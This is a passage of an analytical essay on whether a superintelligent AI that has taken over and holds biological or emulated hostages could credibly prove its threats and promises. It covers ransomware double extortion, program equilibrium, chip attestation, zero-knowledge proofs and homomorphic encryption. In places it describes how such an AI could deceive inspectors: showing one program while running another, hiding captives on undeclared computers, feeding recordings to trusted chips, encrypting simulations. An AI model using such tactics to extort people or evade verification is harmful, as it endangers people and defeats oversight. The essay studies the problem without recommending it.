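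Handing over an emulation also concedes little, because the AI keeps the original file. It gives up no leverage, and nobody leaves its power. The same is true if the counterparty pays for the release of every hostage. The AI can send ten thousand files and promise that it has deleted its own, but deletion leaves no evidence that the counterparty could check.

A stored file may still matter a great deal to the threat, because the AI says it will hurt people after a refusal and doesn't need to be running them beforehand. If a running emulation can suffer, proof that the AI has the files is proof that it could use them to carry out its threat. A counterparty that worries mainly about what happens after it answers might reasonably care more about the files than about how many copies are running now.

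### How ransomware gangs back up their claims

A thief can return stolen data and still keep a copy, and the same is true of an emulation. Maze, the gang that introduced double extortion in November 2019, said it deleted the data of victims who paid, but Meurs and colleagues note that there was no conclusive proof.

Gangs also have to show that they took the data. Some send a picture of the victim's file tree, the list of folders and files on its network. This isn't very convincing, because a criminal can get the picture without copying the files. Others publish a few of the files, which proves only that they have those files.

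In Meurs and colleagues' model, evidence separates thieves from bluffers under much the same condition as the release of a captive. If the victim would pay something anyway to unlock its files, sending evidence must cost a thief less than the damage from publication, and cost a bluffer more than that damage. In an example from a second model by Meurs and colleagues, gangs succeed in stealing data 90% of the time, and publication would cost half the victims 1 and the other half 5. If false evidence costs a bluffer less than 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which thieves and bluffers both send evidence. If false evidence costs more than 1 and real evidence costs less than 1, there is an equilibrium in which only thieves send it. If false evidence costs between 0.9 and 1, neither pattern is an equilibrium. The analysis leaves out equilibria in which criminals randomise, like the one above in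 which only some bluffers fake a captive.

Bluffers have a strong financial incentive to claim they have stolen data. Victims paid in 119 of the 452 attacks the researchers studied. Where the researchers believed data had been stolen, the average demand was about €2.96 million before negotiation and €1.77 million after. Where they classed the attack as involving no theft, it was about €467,000 before and €135,000 after. Victims also paid more often when data had been stolen (37.5% of the time, against 28.9%). A follow-up study of 429 attacks found no significant difference in how often victims paid, but found that victims of data theft paid about 5.5 times as much. Part of this gap may be because gangs put more effort into attacking rich victims.

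Two cases from the police and company files show that evidence can lead a victim to pay or to refuse. In one, the criminals sent a list of the archives they said they had taken. The victim had good backups, so it didn't need the files unlocked, but it paid to keep its customers' data private. In the other, the criminals sent a file tree, and the victim refused to pay after looking through it and deciding that nothing in it was important. The criminals published the data and got nothing. They might have done better if they had not sent the file tree and had left the victim to imagine something worse.

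An AI could make the same mistake. It may not know which humans the counterparty cares about, or how much. Proof that it holds four hundred strangers might frighten the counterparty less than an unproven claim that it holds a city. In the second model, not knowing the data's value to the victim reduced the criminals' earnings by between 0% and more than 20%.

### Who makes a kidnapper keep a promise?

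Evidence that hostages exist doesn't show that meeting the AI's demands will help them. Human extortionists also have trouble convincing victims that paying will help. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) notes that ransomware gangs may offer a kind of customer service, guiding victims through decryption to look reliable. The expense makes sense for a gang that expects more victims, because victims are less willing to pay if they doubt they will get their files back.

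Kidnapping for ransom seems less promising, because a family normally deals with kidnappers only once. In *Kidnap* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how insurers make up for this. A few firms connected with the Lloyd's of London insurance market cover many of the companies and travellers at risk. The negotiators who work with them handle many cases, share what they learn, and try to keep ransoms low so that a quick success doesn't attract more kidnappers. These negotiators will probably hear of the gang again even if the family never does, so a gang that kills a hostage after collecting the money hurts its future business.

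This works only if someone finds out what happened to the hostage. When a kidnapper keeps the bargain, people can see that the hostage has come home. But if an AI promises to stop hurting emulations on its own computers, the counterparty may never learn whether it stopped, and neither will anyone the AI threatens next.

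## Can the AI prove its claims by opening its code and hardware?

An AI could make its promises more believable by offering to show others its program. A human kidnapper cannot do this, because nobody can read a person's plans from their brain. If the AI's program is written to free the hostages when payment arrives, and the counterparty can confirm that this program controls what the AI does, the counterparty no longer has to trust the AI's promise to free them. Game theorists have worked out much of what such openness could achieve, but most of their results assume that the code shown is the code that controls the AI, which an opaque AI would have great difficulty showing.

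### Programs that read each other

Take the end of a hostage crisis, when the two sides have agreed on an exchange. The counterparty will pay 10 and the AI will free its captives. Their freedom is worth 30 to the counterparty, and letting them go costs the AI 2 in lost leverage. (The figures in the hostage examples are invented, as before.) If both sides act at the same moment, without seeing what the other does, the payoffs are:

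| | AI frees the captives | AI keeps the captives |
|---|---|---|
| **Counterparty pays** | Counterparty 20, AI 8 | Counterparty −10, AI 10 |
| **Counterparty keeps its money** | Counterparty 30, AI −2 | Counterparty 0, AI 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever the other side does, the counterparty is 10 better off keeping its money and the AI is 2 better off keeping the captives. So both cheat and get 0, although an honest exchange would have given the counterparty 20 and the AI 8.

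*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by having each player submit a program to a shared computer. Each program can read the other's text before choosing its player's move. Suppose both sides submit the same short program, which carries out its player's side of the exchange if the other program is identical and otherwise does nothing. The texts match, so the exchange goes ahead. If the AI submits anything else, the counterparty keeps the money and the AI gets at most 0 instead of 8. If the counterparty submits anything else, it gets at most 0 instead of 20. Neither can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

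The trick is fragile because, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, even a tiny, irrelevant change to one program, perhaps to a comment, can make the other cheat. Two AIs from different civilisations are unlikely to write identical programs by chance.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. If the rules of proof are sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate.

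The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperate too, which would make the statement true. The formal system can carry out this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate. This works even if the programs are written in different languages, or if they only search for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

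FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could cheat that program without losing its cooperation. Barasz and colleagues therefore describe PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would refuse to cooperate with a program that always cheats. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but cheats unconditional cooperators. In the hostage exchange, an AI built like PrudentBot would give nothing in return to a counterparty that was going to pay regardless of what was in the AI's code.

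These programs deal with what each side will do, so they are relevant to the AI's promise to spare the hostages. They don't show that the hostages exist, because an AI that is bluffing about having hostages could still submit a program that commits it to freeing them.

### Showing evidence only to a safe partner

An AI with real hostages may be able to prove it and still prefer not to. In an earlier example, the AI stood to gain only 10, but revealing the captives' location exposed it to an attack with an expected loss of 12. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies the same difficulty between two countries on the verge of war. One offers to divide a disputed territory. The other has an army that may be strong or weak and is vulnerable in one of two places. If the army is strong, the second country could admit inspectors to prove that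 it deserves a larger share, but the inspectors would also learn where to aim a sneak attack. The country may therefore keep them out, and if its rival thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the two go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let each country use a program that reads the other country's program before disclosing anything. The strong country's program admits the inspectors only if the rival's program commits the rival to an agreed settlement with no sneak attack. Otherwise, the rival learns nothing and is punished. With such programs, the countries can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium, provided it gives each country at least what it could expect while the other was punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome, in which neither country could do better without the other doing worse.

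A hostage-taker could use the same method by revealing the captives' location only to a counterparty whose program ruled out a rescue or a missile strike. This would remove the expected loss of 12, so proof would be worth giving for a payment of 10.

Like the unravelling argument, however, the theorem assumes that nobody can disclose something false, so it doesn't cover a bluffer with a forged prison camp. Conditional disclosure helps an AI that has good evidence but is afraid to show it, and doesn't improve the evidence itself. The counterparty must also be readable, and a human government has no source code to submit. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough for their scheme.

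They also describe a version in which the programs simulate each other. Program A would simulate B, which would simulate A, and so on forever, so each program is given a small chance of cooperating unconditionally at every step, which eventually ends the chain. This means a program that cheats can occasionally gain from it. By their formula, if no payoff exceeds 30 and the chance of unconditional cooperation is 1%, cheating gains at most about 0.6 on average.

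The programs in this design must not be able to detect how far down the chain they are. This matters a great deal for an opaque AI, because a program that could detect it was running in a simulation could behave well there and cheat in the real exchange.

### Is the code on display the code in charge?

An AI on its own hardware can display one program and run another, unlike Tennenholtz's players, whose shared computer runs whatever they submit. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this among the practical obstacles to their scheme, because a player has to demonstrate that the code it has shared governs its behaviour.

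Even if the inspected program is really running, it may not control what happens to the hostages. Tennenholtz assumes that somebody carries out the actions his programs output. In a prison, something has to unlock the doors after the program prints "release". If a second program controls the locks and can override the first, the counterparty has inspected the wrong one. To rule this out, the counterparty would have to trace every route from the code to the doors, through machines that the AI may have designed.

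The verifier also has to understand the code it reads. Marcellino points out in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform* that a superintelligence's "source code" may well be a neural network, and proving things about one could take an unmanageable amount of computation. A commenter doubts that superintelligences will still be neural networks late in an intelligence explosion, when AIs are rapidly improving AI. A new design would help only if it were easier for outsiders to read.

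In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) think program equilibrium has stayed theoretical mainly because neural networks are opaque. In their system, language models write each player's strategy as ordinary code, then read the opponent's code and revise their own. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a small grid world where agents forage together, but none of the players was trying to write misleading code.

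Lin and colleagues also mention Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, which is all the AI needs to convince the counterparty. The AI could write that program simply and attach a proof that a small, well-understood checker can verify. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. Somebody would still have to state the property in mathematical terms. That is easy for "this program never sends more than one message a second", but "this program never hurts anyone" would need a formal definition of hurting someone, and nobody has one that covers simulated minds.

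Without such a proof, even experts can be fooled when they read an adversary's code. A comment on *Constructability*, a proposal for building AI out of plain code, recommends the Underhanded C Contest as a lesson in how hard it is to audit code by an intelligent author one doesn't trust. Contestants write programs that look innocent but do something malicious. In 2003, somebody used the same approach on the Linux operating system, slipping two lines into a copy of its source code. The lines appeared to check whether a user was the administrator, but they used one equals sign instead of two, which made the user the administrator. Linux developers caught the change because it had arrived by an irregular route. A superintelligence could presumably hide malicious code far better, and in a much larger program.

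An honest AI also has reasons to avoid full disclosure. Its source code may contain its plans, its security weaknesses and the secrets it hoped to reveal conditionally. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) doubts that exchanging code is practical for agents. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from its private information. They also suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed computer, where they read each other fully and report only their conclusions. If a copy tries to pass on a forbidden secret, the computer deletes its contents. Cryptography might make some of this unnecessary. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) shows how someone can commit to hidden rules, prove that the rules have stated properties, and later prove that an outcome followed from them. The counterparty can't learn from any of these methods what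 the AI does outside the sealed computer or the hidden rules.

### Who vouches for the chip?

Attestation is meant to show which program a computer is running, using a chip that contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the chip loads a program, it computes a fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if even one character of the program changed. The person checking sends the chip a random number. The chip combines this number with the fingerprint in a message, signs the message with its key, and sends it back. The checker then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and the fingerprint against that of the program the AI has displayed. The random number prevents the AI from reusing an old answer.

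The signature is evidence only if the chip works as described, the manufacturer kept no copy of the key, and nobody has extracted it since. Researchers with physical access to commercial chips have extracted such keys. A superintelligence that has taken over would have the chips, the factories and the manufacturers' records. If it also designed the chip, the signature is just another statement by the AI. A bluffing AI could then produce it as easily as one that holds hostages, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however sophisticated the cryptography.

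The counterparty could send its own chips in cases that erase the chips' cryptographic keys if anyone opens them. Engineers already build such cases, but they design them to resist human thieves, and the AI could study thousands of them before attacking the counterparty's. Even an undamaged chip would receive all its data through the AI's cables, so it might correctly report that it was running a program to monitor the captives while the AI fed that program a recording.

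Trustworthy chips would be most useful with simulated hostages, because the AI could run a hostage on the counterparty's chip. The chip would then attest that a particular program was running, but this would not show whether the program was a person or what programs were running elsewhere.

### Computers that nobody declared

It is easier for the counterparty to confirm that something exists than that it doesn't, because one example is enough. If the AI claims to be running a certain emulation, a single trustworthy chip could establish it. But to check a promise that the AI has deleted every copy, the counterparty needs to know about every computer the AI owns.

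The missing computers needn't be large. On the earlier assumption that an emulation needs as much power as a brain, ten thousand people would run on 200 kilowatts, one five-thousandth of what a one-gigawatt site uses. Stored files need no power. An AI could open 99.9% of its computers to inspection and still have room in the remaining 0.1% for everyone it had ever scanned.

Undeclared machines also weaken the evidence from the declared ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs others and reveals only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure enough how many more experiments the sender can run, and the sender could benefit from choosing among the results, the sender does worse than if everyone knew it would run only one. The parallel with computers is loose, but an AI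 could similarly invite inspectors to the one site where everything was in order, so they would have reason to ask how many other sites it had to choose from.

### Building a successor together

Wei Dai and Tim Freeman have suggested a way for AIs to prove what program they run without reading each other's existing hardware. Two AIs bargain over the design of a new machine, then build it together, each watching the construction closely enough to be sure that the machine runs the agreed program. Both then transfer their resources to it and shut themselves down. Neither has to prove anything about its old code, because that code no longer controls anything.

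In online discussions of the idea, Dai offered a simple model. A construction service takes a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player can then transfer its resources to a machine, which plays on its behalf. The program cooperates if both players choose it and transfer everything, and cheats the other player if only one does. Transferring is safe if the program makes the machine act exactly as the first player would have acted alone whenever the second fails to transfer, because the first player is then no worse off for having gone ahead.

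Dai acknowledged that he was assuming that the necessary technology exists. Others in the discussion objected that the procedure could take a lot of resources, or be impossible for parties separated by interstellar distances, and that it replaces the prisoner's dilemma with a different and easier game. It also requires both builders to understand what they are building. A government working alongside a superintelligence might watch the whole construction and still fail to recognize a step that compromised it.

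Joint construction would show the counterparty how the successor will treat anyone in its custody. If the AI transfers emulations to the successor, the counterparty can examine them there, and if the agreed program frees them on payment, the successor will free them. But the AI could still keep other emulations on undeclared computers. An AI that is bluffing about having hostages could also take part honestly and explain their absence by saying it had let them go.

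The two sides could build a smaller system, such as a jointly inspected custodian that holds the captives and the payment and releases both at once. This would secure the exchange for biological captives, but not for emulations, because the AI could keep copies.

### What governments can check

Governments face a milder version of these problems when they consider agreements to limit AI. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, so verification proposals usually start with the computing sites. Satellite images can show large buildings and their cooling equipment, and inspectors could count the chips inside and compare the total with sales records.

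Other proposals would check what the chips have done. A developer would save copies of a model at many points during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would choose some of the stretches of training between copies at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and check whether the results nearly match. If the developer had faked 1% of the stretches, rerunning 100 chosen at random would expose at least one fake about 63% of the time, and rerunning 300 about 95% of the time. A fingerprint of the finished model could then show that the version in use is the one the inspectors tested.

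These methods are still mostly proposals and prototypes, and they are weakest on the hardest parts of the hostage problem. Repeating a declared training run doesn't reveal undeclared ones, and a fingerprint identifies a model but doesn't predict what it will do. The methods also depend on chips held by the inspected country. Countries do have some advantages over someone dealing with a superintelligence. Their inspectors are about as capable as the people they inspect, they have independent satellites, and defectors may tell them about hidden sites.

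Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a promise closer to the hostage-taker's. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI allowed it to. One obstacle, which they call the power shift, is that a penalty that restrains a country today may seem trivial once that country is vastly stronger. Another, the type shift, is that a government that is sincere now may later change its aims or personnel. They conclude that credible restraint is difficult when rivals are certain that the United States will gain such power alone, although a combination of policy and technical breakthroughs might achieve it. It is more feasible when rivals are unsure, because they need less reassurance.

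Both obstacles apply to an AI that promises to spare its hostages. It may soon be much more powerful than it was when it made the promise, and it may have rewritten itself by then. One remedy Patell and Guest discuss is a "foreclosure guarantee", which makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible instead of merely disadvantageous. The obvious foreclosure guarantee for a hostage-taker is to release the hostages.

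### Confirming a warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear arms control offers an example of inspection that preserves secrecy. To get credit for dismantling a warhead, a country may be willing to prove that the warhead is genuine without revealing how it is built. Physicists have designed a method for doing this and tested it on harmless metal blocks.

The inspectors first need a reference warhead that they are confident is real, for example one they picked at random from a deployed missile. Neutrons sent through it would produce a pattern on a bank of detectors, say 300 counts in one detector and 700 in another. That pattern is secret, so before the test the host loads the detectors, out of the inspectors' sight, with the opposite pattern, 700 and 300. If the warhead being tested matches the reference, the neutrons bring every detector to 1,000, and the inspectors learn nothing about the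 design. If the host substitutes a fake that produces 500 and 500, the detectors finish at 1,200 and 800.

The host could try to cheat by loading one bank of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two banks, and the inspectors decide at random which to use on the reference and which on the object under test. A host with a fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection in one round, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance over ten rounds.

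An AI might want a similar test that confirms its captives exist without revealing its security arrangements. The inspectors would need detectors that the AI couldn't tamper with, random choices that it couldn't predict, and a reference to compare the captives with. A reference for biological humans is easy to find, since the counterparty may have access to other humans. For a simulated person, the inspectors would need a program that everybody already accepts can suffer. The method also establishes only that two objects match. A country that dismantles a hundred genuine warheads may have others in a tunnel, and an AI could add to its simulated captives much faster, since a program can be copied in a second.

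### Transparent threats

Openness can also work against the counterparty, because an AI can use its code to prove a threat as well as a promise. In Tennenholtz's dilemma, the players cooperate because each can see that the other's program will punish cheating. A hostage-taker can similarly display a program that punishes refusal.

Under Tennenholtz's second theorem, a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. In the earlier example, the demand is 10, the harm is 100, and the AI loses 5 by carrying out the threat. The worst the AI can do is hurt the hostages whether or not it is paid. The counterparty then does best to keep its money, which limits its loss to 100. If the counterparty does its worst by refusing to pay, the AI does best to spare the hostages and gets 0. The theorem therefore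 covers any feasible outcome in which the counterparty loses no more than 100 and the AI gets at least 0.

Paying 10 to keep the hostages safe qualifies, and so does paying 99 if the AI demands it. An outcome with no payment and no harm also qualifies, because it gives both sides 0. Perfect transparency makes both extortion and peace possible, and the theorem does not determine which will occur. That depends on factors such as who commits first and whether the counterparty reads the AI's program.

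An AI might find it easier to prove that it will hurt hostages than to prove that it will spare them. Suppose it puts stored emulations in a sealed machine that will run them in agony at noon unless the payment arrives. To make the threat credible, the AI has to convince the counterparty about that one machine. This is difficult because the machine must be open to inspection but safe from sabotage, and the AI must be unable to switch it off after a refusal. But to show that paying will protect the hostages, the AI would have to prove that no other machine has copies of them.

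The payment rule shows how much the AI could gain from proving the threat alone. Suppose the counterparty is certain that the hostages are real and that the AI will hurt them if the counterparty refuses to pay. If we ignore that paying encourages later hostage-takers, the counterparty should pay 10 to avoid a harm of 100 as long as it thinks the AI is less than 90% likely to hurt them even after being paid.

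## Can anyone prove that a simulated hostage exists and suffers?

A signed statement from a chip proves little if the AI controls the chip. A succinct proof, another cryptographic tool, requires no trust in the machine that did the computing. It is a short file showing that a stated program gives a stated output, and the counterparty can check it on its own computer without rerunning the program. An AI could in principle use one to show that it had run a simulated hostage. Cryptography cannot settle whether the hostage can suffer, because that depends on a dispute about consciousness.

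### From a program to a short proof

Suppose the AI wants to prove that it ran an emulation of a certain woman for one minute. It first publishes two fingerprints, one of the emulation program and one of the file describing her brain at the start of the minute. If it later swaps the program or the file, the fingerprint won't match.

The AI then runs the program and keeps a record. In the most popular design, according to *Unaligned Incentives* (2025), the record is a table with one row for each tick of the processor's clock and one column for each register, which holds a number the processor is using. The run is correct if every row follows from the previous one by the processor's rules.

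Checking every row would take the counterparty about as much work as running the emulation. Checking a few at random would be quicker but would almost certainly miss a single false row among billions, and one false row is enough to replace a calm woman with a terrified one. The proof therefore turns the table into polynomials, so that a mistake in one row shows up almost everywhere. Roughly speaking, the rules hold in every row only if two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree up to a million can agree at no more than a million points. If the counterparty compares them at a point chosen at random from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, a false record of that size has about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of passing.

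If the AI knew the point in advance, it could design a false table that passes the check there. So it publishes a fingerprint of the whole table before it learns the point, then reveals the few values needed for the comparison, with evidence that they match the fingerprint. The AI can calculate the point itself by putting the fingerprint through a scrambling function whose output it cannot control. The proof then fits in one message, which would suit two parties light years apart.

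*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that proving one run of a seven-billion-parameter language model took 388 seconds. The proof was 183 kilobytes, and checking it took 2.4 seconds. Such proofs can keep chosen inputs secret, so an AI could prove that it had simulated the woman without revealing her memories.

The mathematics is more reliable than the software. *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, a 2025 assessment published by the blockchain investor a16z crypto, described general-purpose proof systems as full of bugs and estimated that a fully verified one would take at least four years. It also warned that the scrambling step might have undiscovered weaknesses. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) announced the release of a tool that searches for bugs, including the kind that lets a prover convince a checker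 of something false. A superintelligence would presumably be good at finding such bugs and would have no reason to report them. But the counterparty needs only the checking software to be correct, and that software is more than ten times simpler than the software that makes the proofs.

### What would it cost to prove a second of somebody's life?

Making a proof takes far more work than running the program. *Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) presents one of the fastest proof systems, which handles only large batches of the same small computation. Rothblum, who works for a company that builds proof systems, writes that Flock proves standard scrambling functions with less than 250 times the work of computing them. He says systems that can prove any program take between ten thousand and a million times the work of running it.

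Proofs about neural networks fall between these. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model, takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One reason is that AI chips are built for fast, imprecise arithmetic, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic, often with very large numbers. Another is that the prover has to account for every intermediate value. For one step with a seven-billion-parameter model, this meant allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The paper also lists a company's unreviewed claim to generate text with proofs at 53 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second on one chip, which would take much less computation if it holds up.

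Nobody has emulated a human brain, so the computing power required is a guess. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which estimated 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ operations a second, depending on how much detail an emulation needs. The table combines these estimates with two of the overheads above to show how long a million chips would need for one second of a person's experience if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a good AI chip at low precision.

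| Operations per second of experience | Running it | Proving it at 1,000 times the cost | Proving it at 1,000,000 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 10²² | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours | 116 days |
| 10²⁵ | 2.8 hours | 116 days | 317 years |

These figures are very rough, partly because no one has measured the overhead for a brain emulation. But they suggest that an AI might be able to run far more people than it could prove it was running. On the earlier assumption that an emulation uses as much power as a brain, an AI with a gigawatt could run 50 million people. With the same power, it could continuously prove the existence of only 50,000 at a thousandfold overhead, or 50 at a millionfold overhead.

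The extra computation that proofs require today may shrink. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum (2021), in *Proving as Fast as Computing*, constructed a proof system in which the work of proving grows only in proportion to the work of computing. If a superintelligence says that a proof would take too much computation, it may be making an excuse.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a program turns a certain input into a certain output does not show when the program ran. The counterparty can address this by sending a random number and asking the AI to display it on the wall of the woman's simulated room. Everything her brain does after she sees the number depends on it, so the AI cannot have computed that part of the record before receiving the number. The number serves the same purpose as the newspaper in a kidnapper's photograph, except that the AI cannot edit it in afterwards without recomputing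 what follows.

Her record still ends at its last row, and after that the AI might have paused her, deleted her or restarted her from the beginning. The counterparty could ask for a new proof every day, but it would learn nothing about the hours in between. It also wouldn't learn where the computer is, so the proof wouldn't help in a rescue.

Counting hostages is harder. If the AI runs the same simulation of a woman a million times with the same input, every run produces the same record, so the same proof is valid for one run or a million. It also isn't clear how many people those runs would be. Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, asks whether running a brain simulation three times to catch errors, and taking the majority result, creates three minds. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two runs of a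 program produce twice as much experience as one.

The counterparty can at least force the runs to be different. It could send a million random numbers, one for each supposed hostage, and ask the AI to publish a fingerprint of each resulting record. It could then pick 100 records at random and demand proofs of those. If 5% of the records were fake, it would have a 99.4% chance of picking at least one fake. Judging from how the proofs work, this would give the counterparty evidence that many separate runs took place, which samples of stored files could not. But the AI might have created all of these people in response to the request.

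The proof also works with any input file. If a hospital had fingerprinted a scan of the woman's brain before the takeover, a match would show that the file came from that scan. Without an earlier fingerprint, the counterparty could not rule out a good imitation.

Finally, proof that the AI ran a program doesn't show that the program suffers, since the AI could prove just as rigorously that it had run a spreadsheet. Similarly, a16z crypto notes that for software in general, proof of a correct run has limited value if the program is flawed.

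### Proof that requires the harm

Suppose the counterparty asks for proof that the woman is being tortured. To produce it, the AI needs the values in every row of the table, including the rows in which she is in pain. Cryptographers call these proof systems arguments of knowledge, because anyone who can produce an acceptable proof must in effect have the whole record. As far as anyone knows, the only general way to get that record is to compute each row from the one before.

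If computing those rows makes an emulation suffer, the AI cannot produce the proof without making someone suffer. An AI that was bluffing about having a hostage would therefore have to create a victim to pass the test. No published work appears to discuss this problem, so this argument is an inference from how the proofs work.

Proving the harm might also repeat it, because provers recompute every intermediate value in the exact arithmetic that proofs require, as Xia and colleagues describe. If two runs produce twice as much experience, proving that the woman spent a minute in agony could put her through another. Xia and colleagues also describe a way of checking that takes less computation, in which several independent providers run the same program and a referee settles any disagreement. If that program simulated a hostage, each provider would hurt her again by running it.

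The counterparty can avoid most of this by asking for evidence that the AI could hurt her, rather than evidence that it has. Since the threat concerns the future, this may be nearly as useful. The AI can prove that it has her file without running it. It can also prove that the file works by running her for a minute in a pleasant garden, since a program that can simulate her there can also simulate her in a cell.

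There are also several ways in which an AI might prove something that looks like torture without carrying it out in full:

- **Old records.** If the AI tortured her last year and kept the record, most of the harm is in the past. Whether recomputing the values for a proof would hurt her again is debatable.
- **A weak request.** If the counterparty asks only for a program that outputs screams, a simple one will do. If it asks only for her mental state at the end, the AI could write memories of torture into her file and run it for a second.
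- **A weak check.** *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster method, in which the prover fingerprints the whole record and reveals only one path through it. If the counterparty accepted such spot checks, the AI could compute one day of torture, copy the record 364 times and call it a year. Only the joins between the days would break the rules, and a few random checks would almost certainly miss them.
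- **A mathematical shortcut.** An algorithm called HashLife can jump far ahead in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules, by storing the results for patterns it has already met. If a superintelligence found a similar shortcut for brains, it might reach the end of an ordeal without computing every moment of it.

The shortcut would help only with a proof about the result, since a proof of every step still needs every row. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for brains, and it is unclear whether the woman would experience the skipped moments. In an extreme version of this question, Aaronson imagines a table that lists a brain's response to everything its senses could ever receive. He asks whether the table would be conscious and, if so, whether someone would have to look something up in it first.

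### Minds that look like noise

Another approach would be to let inspectors read every number stored in the AI's computers. Even then, encryption could prevent them from telling whether the computers were simulating anyone.

Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. For example, the owner of the numbers 5 and 7 could hide them by adding the secret numbers 100 and 200, which gives 105 and 207. A stranger can add these to get 312 without knowing what they stand for, and the owner can subtract 300 to recover the answer, 12. Craig Gentry was the first to achieve fully homomorphic encryption, which does this for any computation. The data look random throughout to anyone without the key.

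In his talk, Aaronson describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. A computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, and the only copy of the key is in another galaxy. Everyone nearby sees a machine turning random strings into other random strings. The question is whether the machine is producing your consciousness.

In *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, Aaronson recounts a related case suggested by the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails but no decryption key. She uploads her brain to a computer and encrypts the upload in the same way, which requires only a public key. Inside the encryption, the simulated Alice can presumably read the emails. But she cannot tell anyone outside what they contain, because extracting the answer would take as long as breaking the code. Similarly,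 an encrypted hostage might know that she was in pain even though no outsider could find out in a feasible amount of time.

An inspector could not tell an encrypted simulation of prisoners from an encrypted weather forecast. A bluffing AI could encrypt a weather forecast and claim that it was a million people, and an AI that wanted to hide its hostages could claim that their encrypted simulation was a weather forecast. The encrypted data would be about equally likely whether or not the hostages existed (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so inspectors would learn nothing from it. The AI could settle the matter by handing over the key, or perhaps by proving that the data came from an encrypted run of a stated program, although combining encryption with such a proof would add to the already large amount of computation required. If the AI had destroyed the key, even it could not check how its hostages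 were doing.

The counterparty could insist that the AI run everything unencrypted during an inspection, and could treat any encrypted machine like an undeclared one. If the AI objected that this would expose its secrets, the two sides could use something like the sealed computer described earlier. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that reports only whether it found a crime and then discards its memories. They acknowledge that cryptography may still make some things easier to hide.

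All this assumes that an encrypted mind is still a mind. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025) defends that assumption with a thought experiment in which a conscious program is encrypted and the key is kept beside the computer. Decrypting the output gives everything the original program would have produced, perhaps including essays about consciousness, so it would be odd if the experience had vanished. It is hard to believe that moving the key a centimetre away would switch the mind off, and the same is true of every further centimetre, until the key is a light year away. If someone then destroys the key, that distant event shouldn't affect the mind either.

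Each step is open to challenge. A critic could say that encryption disrupts whatever structure consciousness needs, even with the key nearby. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on Aaronson's account of Alice, argues from her own formal theory that Alice has no experiences inside the encryption unless Alice knows the key. In that theory, a program counts as running only if the physical world would be different had the program given a different output. Without the key, Alice cannot tell how her thoughts would affect the encrypted data, so by this test she is not running. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of the same encryption to argue more broadly that no algorithm can generate experiences like those of a particular human being. If that is right, encrypting an emulation of Alice makes no moral difference, because even an unencrypted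 one would not have her experiences.

### Can a checklist detect suffering?

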